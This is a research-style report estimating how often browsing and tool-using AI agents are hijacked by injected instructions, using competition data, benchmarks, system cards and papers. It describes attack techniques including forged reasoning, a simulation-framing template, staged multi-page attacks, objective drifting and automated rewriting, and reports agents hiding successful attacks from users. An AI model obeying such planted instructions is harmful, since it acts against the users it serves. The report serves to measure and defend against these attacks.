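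The scenarios where the agent operated a screen are the most similar to web browsing. Across all models, 3.13% of attack attempts succeeded in these scenarios, compared with 4.82% for tool calling and 2.51% for coding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable when operating a screen than when calling tools (16.2% against 8.9%), as was Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%).

All these rates are lower because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply satisfied the second judge in about half of those. Ignoring the reply would therefore have nearly doubled the measured failure rate.

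More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's failure rate with its score on a graduate-level science test and found a weak relationship that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but one failed nearly twice as often as the other. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

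### Attacks that work on other models

An attacker who can't study a particular agent may still succeed by reusing an attack that worked on another. To measure this, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success rates were much higher than in the original competition because the set excluded the hundreds of thousands of attempts that had failed everywhere. The rate rose from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% against Opus 4.5. It was 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition.

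Attacks transferred much better from more resistant models to less resistant ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the least resistant models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the most resistant model will therefore probably work on its competitors too.

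One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with special controls, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. The most successful general strategy was to forge the model's own reasoning, the technique that Ye and colleagues studied. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, not much more often than several cruder strategies.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks on a single turn, since real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools an agent has. They also turned off extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, for most models. Reused attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. An ordinary user's agent may have been a little harder to fool than the same model in the competition, but this is only one comparison.

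### The benchmark built from the competition

Gray Swan now turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which it updates after new competitions. Anthropic published results from the September 2026 edition in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that describes its tests of the model. That edition has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on many models and ran the tests itself.

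The results are rates within a given number of attempts:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

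Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate of 1.0% understates the risk for a browsing agent. Nearly all of its failures came when it operated a screen, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool calling. These percentages are based on only 5 failures in 7,124 runs, so a few more failures would have changed its score noticeably.

Models that people attacked in a competition tend to do badly on the benchmark, because the attackers adjusted their text until it worked on those models. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets in the competitions that supplied the attacks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody designed any of the 1,804 attacks to beat Fable 5.1, so its score measures how well it resists attacks written for other models. Developers also receive the competition attacks on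 their own models, and if they use them in training, a later model may have an advantage against similar text.

The models were tested under different conditions. Gray Swan ran Claude without its safeguards against prompt injection, but with classifiers that detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older Claude model answers instead of the one being tested. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and made little difference to its failure rate. Other developers' models ran through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards.

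Even with these reservations, Claude models did best in both the competition and the benchmark, which tested different generations of models, so Anthropic's models probably do resist this kind of attack better than most. The size of their lead is much less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did notably better than most in the competition.

### Anthropic's browser test

Anthropic runs a separate test for browsing, with attacks that reach the model through screenshots or the text of a page. Attackers develop the injections against one Claude model (Opus 4.7 in the current version), and Anthropic then reuses them unchanged against newer models. Anthropic selects environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Each environment allows ten attempts, and a program checks whether the injection succeeded.

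The results below are from tests with the company's safeguards off. With its strongest safeguards on, nearly all the attack success rates in September were zero. But the rates without safeguards are a better guide to how well the model itself resists attacks, and to what might happen if a safeguard missed one.

In July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5, the test had 129 environments. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8, the previous model in that line, and in 29.7% against Mythos 5. The rate was 3.70% for Opus 5 without safeguards, and the smaller Sonnet 5 had the best result at 0.93%. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 5 was zero. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was based on that result.

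By September, the test had 110 environments. The July column uses Mythos 5's result for Fable 5 because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

| Model | July, per attempt | September, per attempt | Environments with a success in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.7% (as Mythos 5) | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not yet released | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
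| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |

The drop from 29.7% to 6.04% is probably due to changes in the test, since Anthropic describes no change to the model. Anthropic used a different set of environments and, for the first time, let the hacking and biology classifiers pass requests to older models. The usual replacement was Opus 4.8, which had done no better than Mythos 5 in July, so the new environments probably account for most of the improvement. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had lower rates in September.

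Replacement models raised Fable 5.1's attack success rate. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were against Opus 4.8 and one was against another replacement. Opus 4.8 handled only about 11% of the attempts, and roughly one in six of those succeeded. When Fable 5.1 handled an attempt alone, the success rate was a little under 1%. The overall rate of 2.64% is more relevant for the product because users get whichever model answers, while the lower rate is a better measure of progress in training. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

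Sonnet 5 did best, failing about a tenth as often as Fable 5.1, a more capable model. In Gray Swan's competition, by contrast, the largest Claude model was the most resistant and the smallest was the least. Users therefore can't assume that switching to a bigger model will make their browsing agent safer.

### Progress during 2026

On an earlier version of the browser test, models have improved greatly since the start of the year. The online summary *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports failure rates without safeguards of 80.41% for Opus 4.6, 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview, a later model. These percentages correspond to 119, 82 and 1 out of 148, so they are probably the share of scenarios in which each model failed.

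Mythos Preview had a near-perfect score on an earlier set of attacks, but a few months later its successor, Mythos 5, failed in 29.7% of attempts on the July version. Either the new attacks were much stronger or the new model was weaker, and the published rates don't show which.

Attack success rates have fallen more clearly in tests where the agent controls a whole computer screen, not only a browser. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February system card that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In the September card, Anthropic counted two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 2,800 attempts (200 in each of 14 scenarios), or 0.07%. The attackers may not have been equally good in both tests, but differences between the tests alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop, particularly as the September attacker had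 practised on the same scenarios.

Anthropic has released two more models since the Fable 5.1 card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5.

The card's summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the injection results, because malicious instructions can come from a user as well as from a web page. The same summary reports that Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. The warning is still a reason for anyone deploying a browsing agent not to treat good injection scores as a general safety rating.

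Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) lists the system card's section on prompt injection among the topics of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The 2.64% in the September browser test is the score of Fable 5.2's predecessor, and it may not hold for Fable 5.2, given the jump between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

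Other developers publish little comparable information. VentureBeat's headline about the February card referred to one AI developer that publishes its numbers. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a browser failure rate with safeguards off for their current flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The best public comparison between developers is therefore still Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers earlier models and mixes browsing with other work. The missing figures aren't evidence that a model is weak, but buyers can't check without them.

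### Why the rates do not form a single ranking

Putting all these numbers in one table, with LoginTrap's 86% near the top and Fable 5.1's 1.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark near the bottom, would be misleading because the same model can get very different results on different tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in July the same model obeyed nearly a third of the planted instructions in the browser test. According to Fable 5.1's system card, attacks succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in the computer-use test and in 56.87% when a new automated attacker targeted coding tasks.

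Scores can also differ between editions of the same test. The Decoder put Opus 5's July attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark at 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September it was 4.8%. Between those dates, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and Gray Swan began testing Claude with its blocking classifiers on. Comparing Opus 5's July score with a rival's September score would therefore use a success rate for Opus 5 that is less than half its September rate.

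The measured success rate depends heavily on how researchers choose their attacks. A competition counts every attempt, including those by beginners, which lowers the rate. The rate is higher on a benchmark of proven attacks, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 8.5% to 45%. Attacks developed against one model also tend to work best on that model and, often, on closely related ones, which may be one reason Opus 4.8 did so badly on attacks developed against Opus 4.7.

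Papers also differ in how many attempts they allow. *Conartist* (November 2026), a paper on agents that use computers, applies MUZZLE to new scenarios but limits it to three attempts and three injection places per case. It also had to replace MUZZLE's checker with one suited to its own scenarios. Success rates for MUZZLE in two papers could therefore measure different things.

Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models ran in the same edition of the same test with the same safeguards, and when none of them was used to develop the attacks. The September browser test meets most of these conditions for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so it is reasonable to conclude that Sonnet 5 resisted the attacks better in that test. The results don't support a similar conclusion about a Google or OpenAI model that wasn't tested.

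Every test places an injected instruction where the agent is likely to read it, so these rates don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed in a user's session. An agent comparing hotels in Lisbon might encounter no such instructions or several, depending on which pages it opens and how many.

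## How does the risk grow with the number of pages read?

Let *q* be the chance that a page carries an instruction the agent will read, and *s* the chance that the agent then obeys it. A single page hijacks the agent with probability *qs*. If every page has the same *q* and *s*, and no page affects the next, the agent gets through *n* pages safely with probability (1 − *qs*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hijack in the session is therefore

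1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*

and the agent reads 1/(*qs*) pages on average before the first hijack, counting the page that causes it.

Suppose the user who wants a hotel in Lisbon asks for a thorough search, and the agent reads 100 pages. For illustration, assume one page in a thousand carries a planted instruction, so *q* is 0.1%. Anthropic's browser tests can supply *s* because every test exposes the model to an attack. The table uses the September rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 and the July rate for the older Claude Opus 4.8, all with safeguards off.

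| Model | *s* | Risk in 100 pages | Risk in 1,000 pages | Average pages to first hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0.03% | 0.28% | 357,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0.26% | 2.6% | 37,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 3.1% | 27% | 3,200 |

As long as the risk is small, it is nearly proportional to the number of pages read. Ten times as many pages means ten times the risk for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, and a little less than that for Opus 4.8.

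A single user might reasonably accept a risk of 0.26%, but a company that runs a million such sessions should expect hijacks in about 2,600 of them at Fable 5.1's rate, and in about 31,000 at Opus 4.8's. The hijacks would probably come in bursts, because an instruction on a popular page could reach many sessions at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can likewise send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

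With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the September browser test. This doesn't justify setting *s* to zero, which would make the formula give no risk for a session of any length. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate as high as 0.27% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The attempts were ten repetitions in each of 110 environments, so they weren't fully independent, and the true rate could be even higher.

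### Finding a value for *q*

The 0.1% is a guess. The only measured rate for the open web is the 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, less than a hundredth of that guess. At the measured rate, and with Fable 5.1's *s*, about 21 in a million 100-page sessions would include a hijack.

However, that calculation mixes two kinds of attack. Professional attackers wrote the injections in the browser test, whereas the most common injected instruction on the web is a request for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed real injections between 0.2% and 8% of the time, depending on the model and the page format. Using those rates for *s* gives between 2 and 65 hijacks per million sessions, most of which would spoil an answer without stealing anything. This range is still uncertain because the archive search used to estimate *q* missed some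 injections and counted others that many agents never receive.

The pages that an agent opens while working for real users would be a better source for *q*. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, collected pages that a deployed browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took about 603,000 pages that the agent's injection detector had flagged, and added a daily sample of up to 3,000 pages that matched suspicious patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote twice on each page and kept those with at least four votes out of six. This left 58,036 pages with a planted instruction, six times as many as Khodayari and colleagues found in 1.2 billion addresses.

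Those pages were 5.3% of the candidates, but that figure can't be used as *q* because every candidate had already looked suspicious. Calculating *q* requires the total number of pages the agent read. *q* was 0.1% if that total was about 58 million, and close to the Common Crawl rate if it was about 7 billion. Until someone publishes a total like this, any value of *q* for a browsing agent is a guess.

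*BrowseSafe++* is more useful for estimating *s*. The researchers replayed injections word for word, most of them from real websites, and seven agents obeyed them on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. Fable 5.1's 2.64% falls within that range. But Sonnet 5 obeyed on 2.05% of tasks, about seven times its September rate in Anthropic's browser test, so even for one model *s* depends heavily on the test.

### Why repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts

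The formula assumes that every page carries the same risk, independent of the others. Nobody has published the data to test this for pages, but we can test the same assumption for repeated attempts using Anthropic's browser test, which made ten attempts per environment and reports both per-attempt and scenario-level rates. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same independent 2.64% chance of success, at least one attempt should have succeeded in 1 − (1 − 0.0264)^10, or 23.5%, of the environments. That is about 26 of the 110, but attempts succeeded in only 10.

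Results from the July test, which Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, differ from the prediction in the same direction.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Environments with a success, if all chances were equal | Environments with a success, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 97.7% | 62.8% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 97.1% | 55.0% (71 of 129) |
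| Claude Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 31.4% | 8.5% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 23.5% | 9.1% (10 of 110) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, July | 0.93% | 8.9% | 7.0% (9 of 129) |

Attacks succeed much more often in some environments than in others. All 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from 10 of the 110 environments, where nearly three attempts in ten worked. Attacks on Opus 4.8 worked about half the time in 81 environments and never in the remaining 48. Sonnet 5's results are close to the prediction, but only about 12 attacks on it succeeded, too few to show much of a pattern.

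The gap is wider in Anthropic's computer-use test, which allows 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.14% of the time in July. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, all 14 scenarios would almost certainly have had at least one success, but only 7 did. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts. With equal chances, those successes would have been spread over about 9 scenarios, but they were all in one.

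A better formula lets the chance *p* differ between scenarios and averages over them. The expected share of scenarios with at least one success in *k* attempts is then

E[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]

where E means the average over all scenarios. A convenient choice for the spread of *p* is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). When both parameters are small, most of the scenarios have a chance close to 0 or close to 1. With this choice the average works out as

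1 − [*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)]

Setting *a* to 0.04 and *b* to 1.48 reproduces Fable 5.1's results of 2.6% per attempt and 9.0% within ten attempts. Extrapolated to 100 attempts, the curve gives 17%, compared with 93% if every attempt had the same 2.6% chance. A curve with two parameters can nearly always match two numbers, so the fit is not evidence that the curve is right.

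In Anthropic's 2025 figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, a separate set of strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. A beta distribution matched to the first two figures gives about 85% within 100, which is closer but still too high. A cruder assumption fits better. If 37% of cases were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the three figures would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures are too few to establish that Opus 4.5 behaved this way, but they suggest that many cases were close to immune to those attacks.

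The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface also flattened. The attack success rate reached 78.6% with up to 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed that level by the eighth attempt.

An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the equal-chance calculation predicts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the original injection and rewriting it after every failure. The original worked on 0.49% of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 equal chances would succeed on 27% of tasks, but the attacker succeeded on 65%. Against Kimi K2, an older model, the prediction was 32% and the result 95%. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker did worse than predicted, succeeding on 31% of tasks instead of 73%, and rewriting apparently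 didn't help on many of them. The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of tasks.

### Why attempts are not pages

Fable 5.1's 9.1% is the risk over ten attempts in the browser test, each of which puts an attack in front of the agent during the same task, in the same environment. Reading ten pages in a real session is different, because the pages usually have different texts by different people, and most contain no planted instruction. With *q* at 0.1%, the formula gives a risk of 0.026% for ten pages, more than 300 times smaller than 9.1%.

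The clustering that flattens the curves for repeated attempts also matters much less for pages. The average number of hijacks per session is the sum of the chances for each page, or *nqs*, even if the pages influence one another. The share of sessions with at least one hijack can't be larger than this average. For 100 pages at Fable 5.1's rate, that limit is 0.264%, and the formula gives 0.2637%. For given average values of *q* and *s*, links between pages can therefore make the risk much lower than the formula's result, but hardly any higher.

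One reason the risk could be lower is that injections cluster by site, with an average of 34 injected pages on each affected host in Common Crawl. Suppose the Lisbon agent reads ten pages on each of ten sites, one site in a thousand has the same instruction on every page, and an agent that ignores the instruction once always ignores it. The session then has ten separate chances of a hijack instead of 100, and the risk falls from 0.26% to 0.026%. Real agents are less consistent, so the reduction should be smaller.

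The other is that the agent may be more or less vulnerable throughout a session, for example because of the user's task. This has little effect unless the agent encounters several injections. When *q* is 0.1%, about 9.5% of 100-page sessions contain at least one injection, and fewer than 0.5% contain two or more. Even in a 1,000-page session, modeling this variation with a beta distribution matched to Opus 4.8's results lowers the risk only from 27% to about 23%.

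The formula can seriously understate the risk only if the values of *q* or *s* are too low for the session in question.

### What raises or lowers the risk

Attackers choose where to place their pages. When an agent searches for the library in the licence-key scam that Zscaler described, *q* for the fake documentation page could be close to 100%. If the Lisbon agent is certain to open one such page, its risk from that page is *s*, or 2.64% for Fable 5.1. This is ten times the risk from 100 pages with *q* at 0.1%. An average for the whole web would be almost useless for estimating the risk in that user's session.

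The risk rises further when one attacker controls many of the pages. An agent that lands on a hostile site and follows its links may read a differently worded instruction on each page. The session then starts to resemble repeated attempts on one scenario, so Fable 5.1's figure of 9.1% within ten attempts becomes more relevant than its 2.64%.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually know too little about the target to optimise an attack against it, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair objection to applying the 64-attempt results to one user's session. The objection is weaker for the owner of a busy page, who can change the text between visits and try it on thousands of agents, though they may see little of how each agent responded.

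Other factors lower the risk. An agent that keeps to well-known sites will usually encounter fewer injections, and many of those will be crude. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the instructions they found to 54 templates, and the request for random numbers alone accounted for 3,504 instructions on 373 hosts. If a model reliably ignores those 54 templates, *s* is close to zero for nearly all the instructions in that study. Reading more pages with such instructions then adds almost no risk, though the model may still be vulnerable to a new template.

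A single value of *s* also combines harms of very different severity. After rewriting, the attacker in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks when trying to change the agent's answer, but on only 8% when trying to change something in the application. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%. Estimating the risk of an unwanted booking therefore requires a lower *s* than estimating the risk of a biased recommendation.

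### Direct evidence on page counts

No published study appears to have measured how the share of hijacked sessions changes as the number of pages read grows from, say, 10 to 100 to 1,000. Such a study would be expensive at realistic injection rates because hijacks would be rare. If the risk were 0.26% per session, a researcher who ran 1,000 sessions of 100 pages would expect to see two or three hijacks. Planting more injections would produce more hijacks, but the result would then depend on the density the researcher chose.

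The closest experiment, in Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), is very small. Rashidi gave an agent 20 office tasks, each solvable with three tool calls, and planted one instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the attack succeeded 60% of the time at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and never at the fourth or fifth.

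When the instruction was planted on a later page, the agent had usually finished before reaching it, so these figures are not good evidence that later pages are safer. Rashidi separately recorded whether the agent read the instruction, so it is possible to look only at the runs in which it did.

| Position of the instruction | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that obeyed it |
|---|---|---|
| First call | 18 | 12 |
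| Second call | 7 | 4 |
| Third call | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth call | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth call | 1 | 0 |

Most of the drop after the first call therefore comes from lower exposure. Obedience may also have fallen, but each later position had seven or fewer runs, which is too few to tell. A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never obeyed at any position, partly because it often called no tools.

Rashidi notes that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 67% of the successful attacks. That figure depends on the tasks being short. If an agent reads 100 pages, cleaning only the first would leave the other 99 untouched. The experiment also varied the maximum number of turns, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. Its abstract reports no effect, while its summary of the design shows attack success at the first call rising from 10% with three turns to 65% with five or seven.

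Other tests are short too. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents against simulated attackers, episodes without an attack last 7.41 actions on average, with a limit of 12. The attackers typically asked for their injection at the second or third turn. Results like these can help estimate *s* near the start of a session, but they can't show whether it stays the same at the hundredth page.

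The formula assumes that *s* stays constant during a session. *WebTrap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because its attack on browsing agents succeeded 54.76% of the time on short tasks and 71.43% on long ones. The experiment didn't count pages, so it doesn't show how the risk changes with the number of pages read. If *s* rises during a session, later pages are more dangerous than earlier ones, and the risk grows faster than in proportion to the number of pages.

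## Does a long session make the agent itself easier to hijack?

An agent could become more likely to obey a planted instruction as a session goes on, for three reasons. The text already in the context might make a planted instruction harder to resist. A longer session gives an attacker room to spread an attack over several pages. And text from a hostile page can remain in the agent's plan, summaries or memory after the page has left the context.

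Only some of the evidence comes from browsing agents. The main experiment on context length used single documents, and much of the work on staged attacks and memory used coding agents or simulated tools.

### Adding harmless text to the context

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks with long inputs: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising email. In one experiment, the researchers changed only how much of the paper they gave to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. The planted instruction demanded a high rating, and the attack succeeded if the model gave one.

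| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

After a detector flags an input, PromptLocate finds the planted text so that the software can delete it. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Both defences stopped most attacks when the input was only the abstract, but far fewer when it was the full paper.

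The last row of the table probably contains an error, because its figures match the study's averages over all four tasks. Elsewhere, the study reports 100% for paper review alone with no defence, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with MetaSecAlign 8B. With those figures, the effect of length would be even larger.

The experiment shows that length weakened two defences, but it can't show whether length makes an undefended model more likely to obey injected instructions. The undefended model already obeyed them 92% of the time on the abstract, which left little room for an increase.

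Length also doesn't explain every failure on LongPIBench. SecInfer, a defence that uses extra computation when the model answers, let through at most 1% of attacks on three older benchmarks with short inputs, but 91% on LongPIBench. It let through 92% even when the input was only the abstract, so something other than length must have caused this, such as the type of task or the wording of the attack.

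Liu and colleagues did not identify why the other two defences got worse. Harmless text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or the position of the injected instruction may matter. In code review, the undefended model followed the instruction 53% of the time when it was on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. An agent's software adds each new page to the end of the prompt, so an instruction the agent has just read may be in a position where the model is more likely to follow it.

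Nine detectors also struggled with the long inputs. When tested on the papers, three detectors flagged every harmless paper and two missed every attack. Splitting the text into segments did not solve the problem, because shorter segments caused more false alarms and longer ones caused more misses.

Every LongPIBench test gave the model one fixed document in a single call. The model never searched, opened a page or used a tool, so applying the results to a browsing agent is an inference. The researchers also warn that the results for MetaSecAlign 8B may not hold for its larger version. They tested a more recent model, GPT-5.6, which followed the injected instructions 61% of the time on average across the four tasks with no added defence. Long documents could therefore still mislead a 2026 model, but without a matching test on short documents, that figure can't show whether length made a difference.

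### Meeting the injection early or late

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested actual browsing agents with a benchmark called StakeBench. It uses a working imitation of a shopping site and plants instructions where outsiders can write, such as reviews, ratings and sellers' product details. They ran 264 cases three times on each of four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. The instruction was on the site in 1,872 runs and, for comparison, in the user's own message in the rest.

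| Agent software | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.67% | 68.59% |
| Browser-Use | 52.99% | 53.85% |

These are the success rates per attempt for instructions on the site. Changing the model made a large difference in NanoBrowser and almost none in Browser-Use, so a test of the model alone would not have predicted either result. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models.

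Wang and colleagues also varied how far the agent had to navigate before reaching the injected instruction. They tested Browser-Use with an attack that pushes the agent to buy a particular product, starting some runs on the shop's home page and others closer to the instruction or directly at it. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started on the home page and 97.2% of those that started at the instruction.

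The researchers inspected the runs and found that agents starting from the home page often failed before they reached the instruction, so the result doesn't show that the earlier steps protected the agent. If agents that reached the instruction obeyed it 97.2% of the time from either starting point, about 73% of the full runs must have reached it. Rashidi's small experiment with office tasks had the same problem.

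StakeBench therefore doesn't show whether a long run makes an agent more or less likely to obey injected instructions, but it does show that an agent's mistakes can hide its vulnerability. A more reliable agent will complete more of the steps that lead to a hostile page, so Wang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents.

### Spreading an attack over several pages

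Suppose the attacker wants the Lisbon agent to open the user's account and change a setting. That instruction would look out of place in a hotel review, but an attacker who can write on several pages of the site can lead up to it in steps. The attacker puts a navigation tip on the first page, a notice on the next that visitors must complete a check before booking, and the request for the change only on the last. By then the agent has followed two pieces of advice from the same site, and the request looks like the next step in the booking.

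This works partly because agents are more likely to obey instructions that resemble their task. In StakeBench, attacks that promoted a product from the category the user wanted succeeded 71% of the time in Browser-Use and 79% in NanoBrowser. When the product came from another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%.

*WebTrap* tested a three-page attack of this kind on browsing agents running DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. In a pilot study with 20 runs per setting, agents followed a detour less often when a single instruction on one page covered several steps, only 40% of the time in the more complex environment. The full attack therefore used three instructions, each for a short step. The attackers knew roughly what kind of task the agent would have but not the user's exact request, and they could not change anything once the run began.

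The researchers built websites in which the answer the user wanted was six, eight or ten steps from the starting page. The table shows the attack success rate for tasks in which the attacker's goal involved GitLab. Each rate is based on about 24 runs.

| Attack | 6 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTrap, on three pages | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| Hijacking Text, on one page | 29% | 25% | 58% |
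| Generic Text, on one page | 25% | 21% | 33% |
| Combined Attack, on one page | 4% | 8% | 38% |

WebTrap succeeded most often at every length. The study also tested three attacks planted on a single page. Two never succeeded on six-step tasks but succeeded 4% and 13% of the time on ten-step tasks, and the third failed at both lengths. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a longer browsing task makes an agent easier to hijack. The researchers' explanation is that, as navigation gets longer, the agent more often continues along its current path and gets worse at judging whether that path is correct.

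The evidence is still thin. WebTrap's rise from 50% to 67% is a difference of four runs. Including the tasks with Reddit goals gives rates of 54.76% and 71.43%, which are the basis for doubting that *s* is constant. Those rates are 23 and 30 successes out of 42 runs each, and a gap of that size could be chance. Ten steps is also short for an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls.

A staged attack is also harder for the user to notice. On long tasks, 47.62% of WebTrap runs completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task, compared with at most 17.46% for the other attacks. In those runs, a user who only checked whether the task was finished would see nothing wrong.

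Attackers can automate the splitting of a harmful goal into steps. *Conartist* describes StepJack, a system that generates many ways to split a goal. It scores each version on whether the steps still achieve the goal and on how harmless each step looks, then keeps the best.

### More turns in simulated environments

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how attack success grows with the number of turns the attacker gets. Its agents called tools in simulated workplaces and shops, and did not operate a real browser. In two of the benchmark's five attack types, the user is the attacker, so the overall scores don't measure indirect prompt injection. The most relevant type is task injection, which gets the agent to do the attacker's task alongside the user's by linking the two with plausible intermediate actions. The researchers compared it with a single planted message that told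 the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Qwen-3, success levelled off near 90% by the third turn. On GPT-4o, it was still rising at the fifth turn, when it reached about 80%. Adding turns increased success more than adding rounds of rewriting within a turn.

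GPT-5.1 is the most worrying case because a single-message test would have made it look almost immune. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out the injected task under either attack, so splitting an attack can fail completely. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table.

The AgentLAB curve describes a stronger attacker than most users will meet. On each turn, the attacker saw the agent's response and wrote the next instruction to suit it, so a turn isn't equivalent to a page in a browsing session. WebTrap's attacker planted everything beforehand. Someone who controls a website could react to an agent's clicks, but someone who has left a few reviews could not.

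AgentLAB also tested objective drifting, in which many small hints in product descriptions and search results gradually change what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a shopping agent told to find the cheapest item might come to prefer a certain brand. The attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on GPT-5.1, 15.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

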